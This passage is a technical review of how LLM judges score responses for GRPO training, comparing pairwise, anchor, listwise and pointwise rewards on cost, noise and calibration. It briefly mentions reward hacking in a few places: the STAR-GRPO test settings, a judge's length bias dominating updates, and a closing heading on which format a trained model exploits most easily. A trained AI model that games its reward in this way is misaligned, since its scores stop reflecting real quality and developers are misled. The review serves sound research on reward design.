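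Without supervised training beforehand, ArenaFlow reached a win rate of 55.4%, compared with 35.9% for ArenaRL. ArenaFlow used 248 calls instead of 240 and about 30% more tokens. Its win rate was 48.6% without the extra credit for decisive steps and 41.2% without the stored strategies. The strategies therefore explain more of the gain than the extra credit does, and they help partly by giving the policy better instructions.

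### RRC's anchors

Wang and colleagues offer a second version of RRC that compares each response with a set of anchors instead of with other responses. A fixed reference policy writes the anchors before training, and each response's reward is proportional to the number of anchors it beats. They say this version requires less judging. They describe the number of comparisons needed to pair every response with every other as proportional to n log n, where n is the number of responses, but their own formula, n(n−1)/2, grows with the square of n.

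That error makes the round robin look cheaper than it is, but their main experiments tip the balance the other way. Anchors save comparisons only if there are fewer than (n−1)/2 of them, which means at most three for a group of eight. Wang and colleagues used eight anchors, so each group took 64 comparisons instead of 28. Even with 16 responses, eight anchors would take 128 comparisons, slightly more than the 120 in a round robin. The numbers of calls below follow from their formulas, and the other figures are their results with an 8-billion-parameter judge:

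| Reward | Judge calls per group | Training time | AlpacaEval2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of beating one reference | 8 | 10.5 h | 35.8% |
| Wins against the group | 28 | 13.2 h | 38.7% |
| Wins against eight anchors | 64 | 10.6 h | 39.4% |
| Wins against the group, eight votes | 224 | 15.2 h | 40.0% |
| Wins against eight anchors, eight votes | 512 | 11.8 h | 41.3% |

The results improve as the number of calls grows, so the anchors' small lead over the round robin may just reflect more comparisons. Training time doesn't follow the same pattern. Wang and colleagues attribute the anchor version's speed to writing the anchors in advance, but a round robin needs no anchors. More likely, the anchor version is faster because the judge can compare a response with prepared anchors as soon as that response is finished, while a comparison within the group has to wait for both responses.

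Extra calls don't automatically help. When Wang and colleagues averaged a smaller judge's probabilities over as many calls as RRC uses for comparisons, the policy reached only 30.1% on AlpacaEval2. With the same judge, wins against the group gave 36.4% and wins against anchors gave 35.8%. Votes usually helped, but for a policy that answered without first reasoning, eight votes lowered the anchor version's score from 35.2% to 34.8%. The version that compares responses with one another also repaired cycles when it used eight votes, so the 1.3-point improvement in the table is not due to voting alone.

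Using more anchors improved results up to a point. Eight or 16 were enough for a substantial gain, but with 256 the results levelled off or fell slightly. Wang and colleagues suspect that so many anchors from one policy resemble each other and add little information.

### Fixed or fresh references

Wang and colleagues argue that anchors should come from a fixed policy. If the current policy generated the anchors, they would improve as it trained, and the same response would get lower and lower rewards. This drop matters less in GRPO than it seems, because subtracting the group mean removes any shift that all the responses share. Wang and colleagues did not train with anchors from the current policy, so their experiments don't show which kind works better.

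Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, came to the opposite view while training a model to write creatively. They had considered using a good response from an earlier step as the reference, but found that the policy soon produced better responses. When every response beats the reference, they all get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them.

They therefore pick one response from the current group at random as a reference and compare the others with it. Each of the others gets an advantage of +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't, so a group of eight takes seven comparisons. A response that would beat 70% of the group has a 70% chance of beating a random reference, so over many steps the average reward follows the ranking that a round robin would produce. In a single step, however, the method only divides the group in two. The judge scores both responses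 from 0 to 10, but the reward doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

Jia and colleagues report that this method scored 3.84 on a test based on their own users' requests, compared with 2.83 for training with a scalar reward model. Their pairwise judge was less accurate than the scalar model, however, choosing the preferred text in 57.5% of creative writing pairs compared with 64.7%. Requiring a response to win two votes instead of one raised the policy's score only to 3.86.

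A random reference can also be unusually good or bad, so that nearly all the responses beat it or nearly all lose to it. Jia and colleagues drop such groups from training, which for a group of 16 means any group where 13 or more responses get the same reward. If the judge were perfectly consistent and no two responses were equally good, this rule would discard about two groups in five, after the policy had written all their responses. Noisier verdicts would divide the groups more evenly, so fewer would be discarded. But where generation takes up most of the training step, replacing the discarded responses could take more computation than the method saves on comparisons.

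## Can one judgment of the whole list replace many comparisons?

A judge can rank the whole group of responses in one call instead of comparing them in pairs. In the most closely controlled test so far, rewards from such rankings improved a policy's writing more than rewards from separate scores did, but less than rewards from comparing every pair. The published evidence covers lists of up to about ten short responses, fewer than the 16 per group that NVIDIA and DeepSeek used.

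### From human rankings to pairs

OpenAI used rankings to save human labellers' time. For InstructGPT (2022), a predecessor of ChatGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. OpenAI then split each ranking into every possible pair and trained a scalar reward model on the pairs. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairs, and the labeller reads nine texts instead of the 72 they would read in 36 separate comparisons.

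A ranking of n responses implies n(n−1)/2 pairwise relations, as many as a round robin produces, but they are not independent. If A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C. In a ranking of 16, the 15 relations between neighbours determine the other 105. The relations also share errors, so a labeller who misreads the best of nine responses and puts it last gets eight relations wrong. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs together as if they were unrelated, its reward model overfitted, so OpenAI kept all the pairs from each prompt in the same training batch.

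### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model gives the probability of a whole ranking, as the Bradley–Terry model does for a single comparison. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on. For three responses with hidden quality scores s_A, s_B and s_C, the formula is:

P(A, then B, then C) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) + e^(s_C)) × e^(s_B) / (e^(s_B) + e^(s_C))

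If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with probability 66.5%, and B then beats C with probability 73.1%. Multiplying the two gives 48.6% for the order A-B-C. The reverse order has a probability of 2.4%. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Three independent Bradley–Terry comparisons with the same scores would form a cycle about 13% of the time. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models compare every pair among four responses. They found cycles in 5.0% of groups with GPT-5.2 and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. A single ranking can't contain a cycle, but the judge may be just as unsure about the order.

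A developer can train a reward model on many such rankings, just as on pairs. But fitting the model to a single ranking doesn't give usable rewards, because the gaps between the scores grow without limit, as they do for an unbeaten response in a Bradley–Terry fit. In GRPO, a listwise judge can instead score each response, or the developer can assign a fixed reward to each place in the ranking.

### What a single call saves

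*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a listwise judge with 8 billion parameters. The judge reads a principle, such as a preference for accuracy over length, along with the prompt and all the responses. It then reasons in writing, scores each response from 1 to 5 and ranks them. Judging ten responses takes one call instead of 45 comparisons. But token counts understate the computation needed for long lists, because a language model relates each token to all the earlier ones, so later tokens take more computation.

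A single call can also take longer than many parallel ones. If a judge needs 9.5 seconds to discuss one response, discussing 16 at the same length in one verdict takes about 152 seconds, while 16 separate calls could finish in 9.5 seconds with enough GPUs. Yu and colleagues limited the whole verdict to 2,048 tokens, or about 200 per response for a list of ten. Dropping the reasoning would shorten the verdict further, but it lowered the judge's accuracy on their own benchmark from 81.9% to 73.9%.

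### Accuracy against other formats

Yu and colleagues compared their judge with others on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge prefers correct responses. In its hard cases, the correct response is concise and the wrong one is detailed and well formatted.

| Judge | Format | All cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAnything, 8B | Listwise | 86.4% | 84.4% |
| RM-R1, 32B | Pairwise | 83.9% | 76.7% |
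| RM-R1, 7B | Pairwise | 72.4% | 68.1% |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | Pointwise | 72.6% | 52.6% |

These results don't isolate the effect of the format, because RewardAnything was trained to follow written principles and the other judges were not. All the judges received the same principle, which put accuracy before style and length, and the hard cases measure whether a judge does that.

Yu and colleagues' own benchmark contains 1,002 rankings. Judging whole lists, RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of the pairs in them correctly, close to the 82.5% that GPT-4.1 reached the same way. The best of three pointwise models reached 71.4%. The test included no pairwise judge because comparing every pair in long lists would have taken too much computation. In a separate experiment, training the judge on pairs instead of lists lowered its accuracy to 73.2%, but that experiment tested what data to train a judge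 on, not how best to use one.

*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it uses the same model in both formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged translations separately and then in lists of two to four. Its average accuracy over six tests rose from 56.2% to 70.1% when it judged lists. The largest gain, from 51.3% to 88.9%, came on a test where each list had only two translations, one human and one machine. On the other five tests, the average rose from 57.2% to 66.4%. Part of the gain came from breaking ties, since a tie counted as an error unless the reference ratings also tied.

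The same study gives a reason to doubt that judging whole lists is worth the extra compute. GRRM, a listwise judge with 7 billion parameters, averaged 64.4%, while a scalar model trained from the same base model on the same data averaged 62.1%. Without the test that compares human and machine translations, the scalar model was slightly ahead, at 62.8% to 62.5%. The scalar model also takes much less compute to run.

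### Training policies on listwise rewards

Yu and colleagues used RewardAnything to train a policy on 2,000 safety prompts. The policy refused slightly fewer harmless requests than one trained with Skywork's pointwise model, and GPT-4.1 preferred its writing. But only RewardAnything could follow the principle that described the desired behaviour. The experiment also didn't include a policy trained with a pairwise judge.

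Yang and colleagues trained translation policies with groups of four. On Chinese-to-English translation, the policy scored 89.9 out of 100 when trained with GRRM, 89.0 with a generative pointwise judge and 88.9 with the scalar model. GRRM's lead was much larger for translation out of English, mainly because the policies trained with the other two judges often answered in English instead of the requested language.

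Liu and colleagues trained two policies on 1,000 user prompts, always with Qwen3-32B as the judge, and repeated each run five times. The pairwise reward was the win rate over all pairs. Arena-Hard tests difficult requests, including code and mathematics, and WritingBench tests writing.

| Reward | Arena-Hard, 14B policy | WritingBench, 14B policy | Arena-Hard, 8B policy | WritingBench, 8B policy |
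|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1 | 7.95 | 49.2 | 7.65 |
| Pointwise | 48.4 | 8.12 | 50.2 | 7.86 |
| Listwise | 49.4 | 8.24 | 50.8 | 8.11 |
| Pairwise, all pairs | 51.6 | 8.44 | 51.9 | 8.39 |

On WritingBench, one ranking per group produced about 60% of the gain from comparing all pairs, for both policies. That is a large share, given that a group of eight takes one call instead of 28. On Arena-Hard, listwise rewards beat pointwise rewards by a margin small enough to be chance, and for the larger policy they produced almost none of the pairwise gain. On the first turn of MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the larger policy did best with pointwise rewards, scoring 7.93, compared with 7.58 for pairwise and 7.33 for listwise.

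### Lists of images in robot control

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested ranked lists with a simulated robot arm that learned to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model, ranked images of the arm's attempts by progress on the task. A reward model trained on these rankings then supplied the rewards, so GPT-5.6 Luna did not have to examine every attempt.

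In the main experiment, every method collected four judgments per training iteration. The lists were fitted with Plackett–Luce and the pairs with Bradley–Terry. The table gives the mean success rate over five runs:

| Judgments per iteration | Requests | Drawer | Door | Button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four lists of three | 4 | 74% | 40% | 22% | 45% |
| Four lists of four | 4 | 86% | 48% | 41% | 58% |
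| Four lists of five | 4 | 81% | 54% | 26% | 54% |
| Four pairs | 4 | 89% | 39% | 38% | 55% |
| Four pairs, analysed before judging | 8 | 92% | 39% | 28% | 53% |

Four lists of four imply 24 relations, six times as many as four pairs provide, but the average success rate was only three points higher. This is consistent with many of the relations being redundant, although standard errors of up to 20 points on single tasks could hide a real gain. Breaking the rankings into pairs and fitting Bradley–Terry did about as well as fitting Plackett–Luce to the full rankings, with no significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

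Katkuri and colleagues also tried a single list of three images per iteration on the drawer task. This took 182 requests per run, compared with 728 for single-step pairwise judging and 1,456 for the two-step version. Mean success with the list was 49%, with individual runs ranging from 0% to 85%, compared with means of 89% for single-step and 92% for two-step pairwise judging. With five runs, the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.093 and 0.116). The judge also saw three images per iteration instead of eight, so the list needed fewer requests partly because it covered less of the robot's behaviour.

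### Dependence on the other responses

A listwise score measures a response relative to the rest of its list. Yang and colleagues warn that the best translation in a uniformly poor group may still get a high score. This does little harm within GRPO, since the best of a poor group gets a positive advantage with pointwise scores too. But the scores become misleading if a developer uses them to monitor progress or splits a group into several lists and pools the results.

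There is little good evidence on how much a response's score changes when the other candidates change. The closest evidence concerns the accuracy of rankings. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a judge ranked pools of answers in one call and was less reliable on questions where correct answers were rare. This held across 12,184 questions even when every pool contained exactly two correct and six wrong answers, so the number of correct answers in the list does not fully explain the errors. Harder questions may produce more convincing mistakes, which could affect any judging format. In training, rankings may therefore be least reliable where a rare correct response would be most valuable.

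### Order and shared errors

The order in which responses appear can affect how a judge ranks a list, as it can in paired comparisons. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), a study of how well models control the style of their writing, had models rank all the responses in one call, with the responses shown in random order. In one setting, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked the first response last in 72.5% of cases, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 38.9%. With five responses per list, chance would give 20%. In another setting, the figures were 4.0% and 13.3%, so a correction measured on one task may not suit another.

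Random order prevents position bias from consistently favouring one kind of response, but leaves a lot of noise. Showing the list forwards and backwards cancels a bias that grows steadily with position. It doesn't cancel a penalty for coming first, which falls on the first response in one reading and the last in the other. The judge must read the list in 16 different orders to give each of 16 responses every position once. That means reading 256 responses, more than the 240 in a round robin of paired comparisons, though in far fewer calls.

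One misreading can also distort the whole group's rewards. If a judge overlooks the conclusion of A, the best of eight responses, and ranks it last, every other response moves up one place. With evenly spaced rewards, A's advantage falls from +1.53 to −1.53. The advantage of E, the fifth best, rises from −0.22 to +0.22, so GRPO makes E more probable instead of less. In a round robin, one wrong comparison changes the win counts of only two responses. But if the judge misread A every time, the round robin would produce the same wrong ranking.

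Katkuri and colleagues discarded any output that was not a valid ranking. In GRPO, discarding a ranking would leave the whole group without rewards, whereas a failed pointwise call loses only one score.

### How long can the list be?

No published experiment appears to measure how list length affects accuracy while keeping the judge and the kind of response the same. The robot study varied the length only from three to five and found no steady trend in success. Yang and colleagues trained GRRM on lists of two to four and expect that much larger groups could reduce its accuracy.

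RewardAnything provides evidence on somewhat longer lists. Its benchmark has about 32 pairs per ranking, or eight to nine responses, and its training data has about 43 pairs, or nearly ten responses. An accuracy of 82% on such lists is useful but leaves almost one pair in five in the wrong order.

The responses must also be short. Yu and colleagues capped the judge's input during training at 2,048 tokens, so ten responses could average at most about 200 tokens each. Sixteen agent transcripts of 20,000 tokens each would total more than 150 times that limit.

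OpenPipe's *RULER*, a tool for training agents, has a judge score several transcripts together. OpenPipe reports that the resulting policies slightly outperformed ones trained with hand-written rewards on three of four tasks, but this doesn't show how a listwise judge compares with other judges. To shorten the judge's input, OpenPipe includes any opening that the transcripts share only once. If 16 transcripts of 20,000 tokens each began with the same 2,000 tokens, this would save 30,000 tokens, or about 9%.

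For larger groups of short responses, a developer could use several overlapping lists. A group of 16 could be split into three lists of six, each with the same anchor and five other responses, so the judge would read 18 responses in three calls. Differences in the anchor's score would show how the scale had shifted between lists, but an error in that score would affect all five responses judged with it.

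## Does scoring responses one at a time lose resolution or calibration?

When a judge scores each response alone, other responses can't shift its scale, as they can with a listwise judge. But the judge also has nothing to compare the response with, so it may have poorer resolution between similar responses to the same prompt, or poorer calibration across prompts. Poor resolution does more damage than poor calibration in GRPO, because the algorithm compares scores only within a group of responses to the same prompt.

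### Which errors cancel

In an appendix to *RRC*, Wang and colleagues prove which errors leave the advantages unchanged. Suppose a judge's scores follow this rule for every response to a prompt:

score = b × quality + d, with b greater than 0

The advantages are then the same as if the judge had reported the true quality, even if b and d differ from prompt to prompt. For example, if four responses have true qualities of 9, 6, 5 and 4, a harsh judge that halves every quality and subtracts one gives them 3.5, 2, 1.5 and 1. Both sets of numbers give advantages of +1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07.

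An error that affects some responses more than others does not cancel. If the judge can't tell apart responses above a 6 and gives them all a 6, the scores become 6, 6, 5 and 4, and the second response's advantage rises from 0 to +0.90.

The rule also requires that the judge's score be the only reward. Wang and colleagues gave 0.1 points per win and, when their policy reasoned before answering, added one point for a correctly formatted response. Their results were stable when a win was worth between 0.05 and 0.5 points but worsened above 1. They suspect that large values amplify noise, but according to their own proof, a constant factor should cancel out. More likely, larger values made the formatting point count for less.

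### How normalisation amplifies noise

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels differences in scale, but it also enlarges meaningless differences between scores. Scores of 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86 have a standard deviation of 0.007 and produce advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 produce the same four advantages. In a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference, as Gao and colleagues point out in their analysis of GRPO as a tournament. The better-scored response gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether their scores differ by 0.6 or 0.001.

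If a judge's errors are independent of quality, the variance of its scores is the variance of true quality plus the variance of the errors. In the table, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the spread of true quality varies. The last column assumes normal distributions.

| Standard deviation of true quality | Standard deviation of scores | Effect of a 0.02 error on the advantage | Noise as a share of the advantages' variance | Pairs in the right order |
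|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.201 | 0.10 | 1% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 0.063 | 0.32 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 0.028 | 0.71 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.89 | 80% | 65% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but an error of 0.02 has nine times as much effect in the last row as in the first. If a policy's responses become more alike during training, the policy moves down the table, and the judge's errors have more effect even if the judge doesn't get worse.

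Random errors mostly slow training down because they point in different directions on different prompts, but consistent errors add up. If a judge gives longer answers an extra 0.02, that bonus hardly matters while the responses differ widely in quality, but it can dominate the update once they are nearly equal. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training image generators, calls the result an "illusory advantage". It shows that, for given deviations from the group mean, the size of the update is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the scores.

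They replace scores with win rates, partly because win rates spread more widely. A wider spread doesn't help by itself, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If eight responses are equally good and every comparison is a coin flip, the win rates still have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a perfectly consistent ranking. Normalisation then produces full-sized advantages that are entirely noise. Win rates help only to the extent that direct comparisons are less noisy than differences between scores.

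Another option is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Gao and colleagues do. An error of 0.02 then changes the advantage by about 0.02 in every row of the table. But differences in scale no longer cancel, so prompts whose scores vary widely change the policy more. This variant therefore needs better calibration across prompts.

*STAR-GRPO* (2026) keeps the normalisation but adds a second assessment of every response. It uses the paired assessments to estimate how reliable the scores are, then shrinks the advantages of unreliable groups. In two reward-hacking settings, this limited the influence of poorly supported scores.

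Rounding scores to a few levels would hide small errors, but it creates ties. *PAPO* (2026) measured the effect of ties with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As a 7-billion-parameter model improved, the share of responses with an advantage of zero rose from about 40% to 69%, because in more groups the responses were all right or all wrong. A judge with few score levels would have a similar problem once most responses reached the same level.

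### Evidence from training agents

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues measured the noise in a judge's scores. They took the group of responses to one example query during training and had the judge score each response several times. The scores of a single response varied about as much between repeats as the scores of different responses varied within the group. Zhang and colleagues also say that, as a policy improves, these scores cluster in a narrow range, for example 0.8 to 0.9.

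The spread within the group came from a single round of scoring, so it already included the noise. If the standard deviation of the noise is 80% of that of the observed scores, noise accounts for 64% of their variance. If the two standard deviations are equal, the scores provide no evidence of a real difference between the responses. But this was one query, chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often a group is that noisy. Averaging several scores also reduces this kind of noise, and Song and colleagues used repeated scoring to remove ties.

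Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) had trouble with both formats in *QUEST*, where they trained agents to search the web and write research reports. They first had a judge score each report on its own, marking every criterion in a rubric as not satisfied (0), partially satisfied (0.5) or satisfied (1). In about half of all cases, the total was near 1. They suspect that judges tend to give high scores when they have no reference for comparison. The three-level scale probably contributed, since an adequate passage and an excellent one can both satisfy a criterion.

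Such scores can give GRPO a wrong signal or no signal. If seven of eight reports score 1.0 and the judge wrongly gives the eighth 0.9, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38.

Xie and colleagues then compared each report with one written by a stronger teacher model, awarding 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The policy lost nearly every time, so almost all the rewards were zero. Jia and colleagues had anticipated the opposite problem, in which the policy becomes so much better than its reference that it wins every time. Recording only a win, tie or loss against a single reference distinguishes between responses only when they are about as good as the reference.

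The final design keeps the reference but also records the size of the gap. The judge reads both reports and scores each from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The weighted totals, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then give:

relative score = candidate's total / (candidate's total + reference's total)

A relative score of at least 0.5 earns a reward of 1. Below that, the reward drops by 0.25 for each 0.025 step in the score, reaching 0 for scores below 0.425. Suppose the reference's total is 0.80 and three candidates have totals of 0.78, 0.70 and 0.60. All three lose to the reference, so win-or-lose verdicts would give them the same reward. Their relative scores are 0.494, 0.467 and 0.429, which earn 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Each report still needs only one call per judgment, though the judge has to read the reference every time.

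The fixed thresholds make calibration necessary again. If the judge is too harsh on the reference for one prompt, every candidate may pass 0.5 and earn the full reward, and GRPO can't recover the differences the thresholds removed. Xie and colleagues describe the two failed attempts as preliminary experiments and don't report how policies trained on the three kinds of reward compared.

### Averaging over the possible scores

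Some of the resolution that single scores seem to lack is present in the judge and disappears when it writes down one number. Before writing a score, a language model assigns a probability to each possible token. Suppose the probabilities for two responses are as follows:

| Score | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 0% | 0% | 55% | 40% | 5% | 7 | 7.5 |
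| Second response | 5% | 40% | 55% | 0% | 0% | 7 | 6.5 |

Taking the most likely score produces a tie, while the means differ by a full point.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this with four judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs with known preferences. For the single scores in the table, the judges rated each response from 1 to 9 without reasoning first. A tie counts as half right. The last column gives each judge's best result from several ways of judging both responses together, always in both orders.

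| Judge | Single scores, most likely | Single scores, mean | Best pairwise result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 76.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 71.0% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 71.0% |

Averaging raised the accuracy of single scores by 4 to 9 points without any extra calls. For the three small judges, averaging made single scores more accurate than every pairwise method, even though those methods process each response twice. Only GPT-4o did better with pairs. The researchers think a judge must be fairly capable to make use of a second response. All four judges date from 2024, so today's stronger judges may resemble GPT-4o more than the small models.

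Much of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the mean scores favoured the right response on 72% of those. A finer scale could not replace averaging. With 99 possible scores instead of nine, ties rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o and fell from 35% to 24% for Llama.

Averaging also improved calibration on MT-Bench, where several people had judged many of the pairs. The squared error between the preference implied by the scores and the share of people who agreed with it fell from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama.

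More recent work supports averaging but not any particular scale. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that scores based on the whole distribution usually beat single decoded scores, and that the best range of scores varied with the judge and the dataset. They also combined the distributions of several judges, weighting each judge differently on each example. This beat the strongest single judge in 12 of 16 settings, with an average gain of 0.039 in rank correlation. Running several judges takes more compute, whereas averaging one judge's distribution adds almost none if the developer has access to its token probabilities.

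### Why reasoning collapses the probabilities

Averaging works less well once a judge has reasoned in writing. Suppose a judge's reasoning would favor A 60% of the time and B the rest. Once it has written "A is clearer and more accurate", the probability that it names A is near 100%. If it had argued for B, that probability would be near 0%. Neither probability reflects the 60/40 split, because the judge's uncertainty was about which reasoning it would write.

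Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this narrowing by rescaling the possible verdicts from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o gave single scores on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its distribution was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 after a brief one. When it chose directly between two responses, the figure fell from 0.065 to 0.002, which leaves almost nothing to average. For Llama, the mean of its single scores gave the right answer 79.3% of the time without an explanation and 72.7% with one.

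This collapse is part of Wang and colleagues' explanation in *RRC* for why their reasoning judge lost most of its lead when they used its probabilities as rewards. They give no measurements of the collapse, but they did train policies with a version of the judge that didn't reason. If collapsed probabilities were the main problem, removing the reasoning should have helped. These are the results on AlpacaEval2 for a policy that reasoned before answering:

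| Reward | 3-billion-parameter judge | 8-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after reasoning | 31.4% | 35.8% |
| Probability without reasoning | 32.4% | 35.1% |
| Wins against the group | 36.4% | 38.7% |

Removing the reasoning made little difference, while counting wins helped with both judges. Without reasoning, the judge may have been less accurate, which could have cancelled the benefit of more informative probabilities. Counting wins also uses several comparisons per response, while each probability comes from only one. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for counting wins than for collapsed probabilities as the explanation.

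A developer could recover the lost uncertainty by sampling the reasoning many times and averaging the verdicts. In the example above, the average would approach 60%. But this loses the main advantage of using probabilities, that they take only one call.

### Measured calibration

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested the calibration of pairwise verdicts on 490 pairs. It compared asking the judge to state the probability that response A is better with reading that probability from the verdict's token probabilities.

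| Range of probabilities | Stated, average | A won | From tokens, average | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average error over the five ranges was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. When token probabilities implied near certainty that A was better, A won only 61% of the time. Stated probabilities were still far from reliable. In the range where they averaged 0.69, A won slightly less than half the time.

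Overconfidence of this kind is less harmful in GRPO than it appears from the table. Suppose a judge compares eight responses with a reference and gives five of them a probability of 0.98 and three 0.03. Replacing these numbers with the observed win rates of 61% and 31% would leave every advantage unchanged, because GRPO normalises rewards within each group. Poor calibration does harm here by reducing resolution. With no probabilities in between, the five favoured responses get the same reward even if one is far better than the others.

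Overconfidence affects more than one judge. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found it in a study of 14 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, on JudgeBench, a benchmark for language model judges.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) improves the calibration of pairwise judges by asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 30% when it comes second. Either answer alone looks fairly confident, but the average of 60% shows that the judge is unsure. On several benchmarks, this average predicted the judge's errors better than standard measures of confidence. *SCOPE* then withholds the least certain verdicts to keep the error rate among the rest below a chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, the actual rate was 9.7% to 9.9%. In online training, a developer could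 treat the withheld verdicts as ties, though asking in both orders doubles the number of calls to the judge.

Single scores can look well calibrated on easier tasks. *PRECISE* (2026) had Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, rate from 0 to 1 how relevant a document was to a search query. It gave nearly all relevant documents at least 0.5, mostly 0.8 or more, and gave most irrelevant ones 0.4 or less. This is mainly evidence of good separation, though the paper describes it as excellent calibration. A judge that gave every relevant document 0.8 and every irrelevant one 0.4 would separate them perfectly but be poorly calibrated, because none of the documents rated 0.4 would be relevant when about 40% should be. Telling relevant documents from irrelevant ones is also much easier than separating eight similar answers, so the result is weak evidence about resolution late in training.

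### What win rates leave out

Even noisy single scores can show how good a whole group of responses is, whereas win rates within a group always average 0.5. If all eight responses to a medical question recommend a dangerous dose, a competent pointwise judge would score them all low. GRPO doesn't use this information, because it subtracts the group mean and so reinforces the least bad response with either kind of reward. But a developer can use it to drop the prompt, send it for review or notice that the policy has stopped improving. Comparisons with a fixed reference can serve the same purpose, as the relative scores in *QUEST* do.

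Win rates also don't measure how much a difference between responses matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm whose only data are which of two responses is better can always find the model a developer would prefer. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer and another improves the style of an essay. One developer cares more about the medical error and another about the style, but both agree on which answer and which essay are better. Their comparisons are identical, so any such algorithm must choose the same model for both, which will be wrong for one of them.

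A Bradley–Terry model gives each response a numerical score, but it doesn't solve the problem because it infers the size of an improvement from how often people choose the better response. Nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

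Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected more than 25,000 judgments from five people, who said naming an amount took only about 6% to 10% longer than choosing the better response. In a simplified experiment with 401 cases, training on the amounts selected the model the person preferred overall in 90.3% of them, compared with 83.3% for training on choices alone.

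Whitfill and Slocum also used variants of DPO to train one language model on the amounts and another on the choices. On held-out pairs, the two models favoured the better response about equally often, at 51.6% with amounts and 51.1% with choices. When the pairs were weighted by the amounts, the model trained on amounts did better, at 56.7% compared with 52.8%. On pairs that differed only in style, it did worse, at 55.6% compared with 66.7%. This fits their explanation that the amounts direct training towards the differences people care about most.

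These results support recording the size of a preference, but not scoring responses one at a time. The people who named amounts saw both responses, so their answers were pairwise judgments. NVIDIA's judge and the one in *QUEST* also take two responses together and give each its own score.

Standard GRPO would also discard much of the information about how much better one response is than another. Suppose two responses to a medical prompt have true values of 0 and 100, and two responses to an essay prompt have values of 10 and 10.2. After normalisation, each pair gets advantages of −1 and +1, so the essay prompt counts as much as the medical one. To give the medical prompt more weight, a developer would have to weight the prompts or stop dividing by the standard deviation. Either change makes training depend on whether the judge uses the same scale across prompts.

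### Judges trained on absolute scores

In the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of training data for a judge and chose absolute scores. They fine-tuned the same type of vision-language model on each. One judge learned from people's ratings of single images on a five-point scale, and the other from people's choices between two images, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training Alibaba's image generator. They report that the judge trained on ratings led to better texture and fewer visible flaws. They attribute this to the ratings, which record how good an image is, not only which of two is better.

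Their evidence for this conclusion is limited to sample images for three prompts, with no measurements. They say the comparison isolates the effect of the training method, but the instructions to the annotators differed. Those who rated single images judged visual quality and realism. Those who chose between images had to consider first whether each image matched the prompt, then distortions, and then texture and beauty. The second judge may therefore have learned different criteria from the first.

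Xu and colleagues also average over the score distribution, weighting each score from 1 to 5 by the probability their judge assigns it. If the judge assigns 10% to a 3, 60% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the reward is 4.2. But the judge writes out its reasoning before it scores, which may narrow the distribution and remove part of the benefit of averaging. They don't report how wide the distributions were.

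## Which format is easier for the trained model to exploit?

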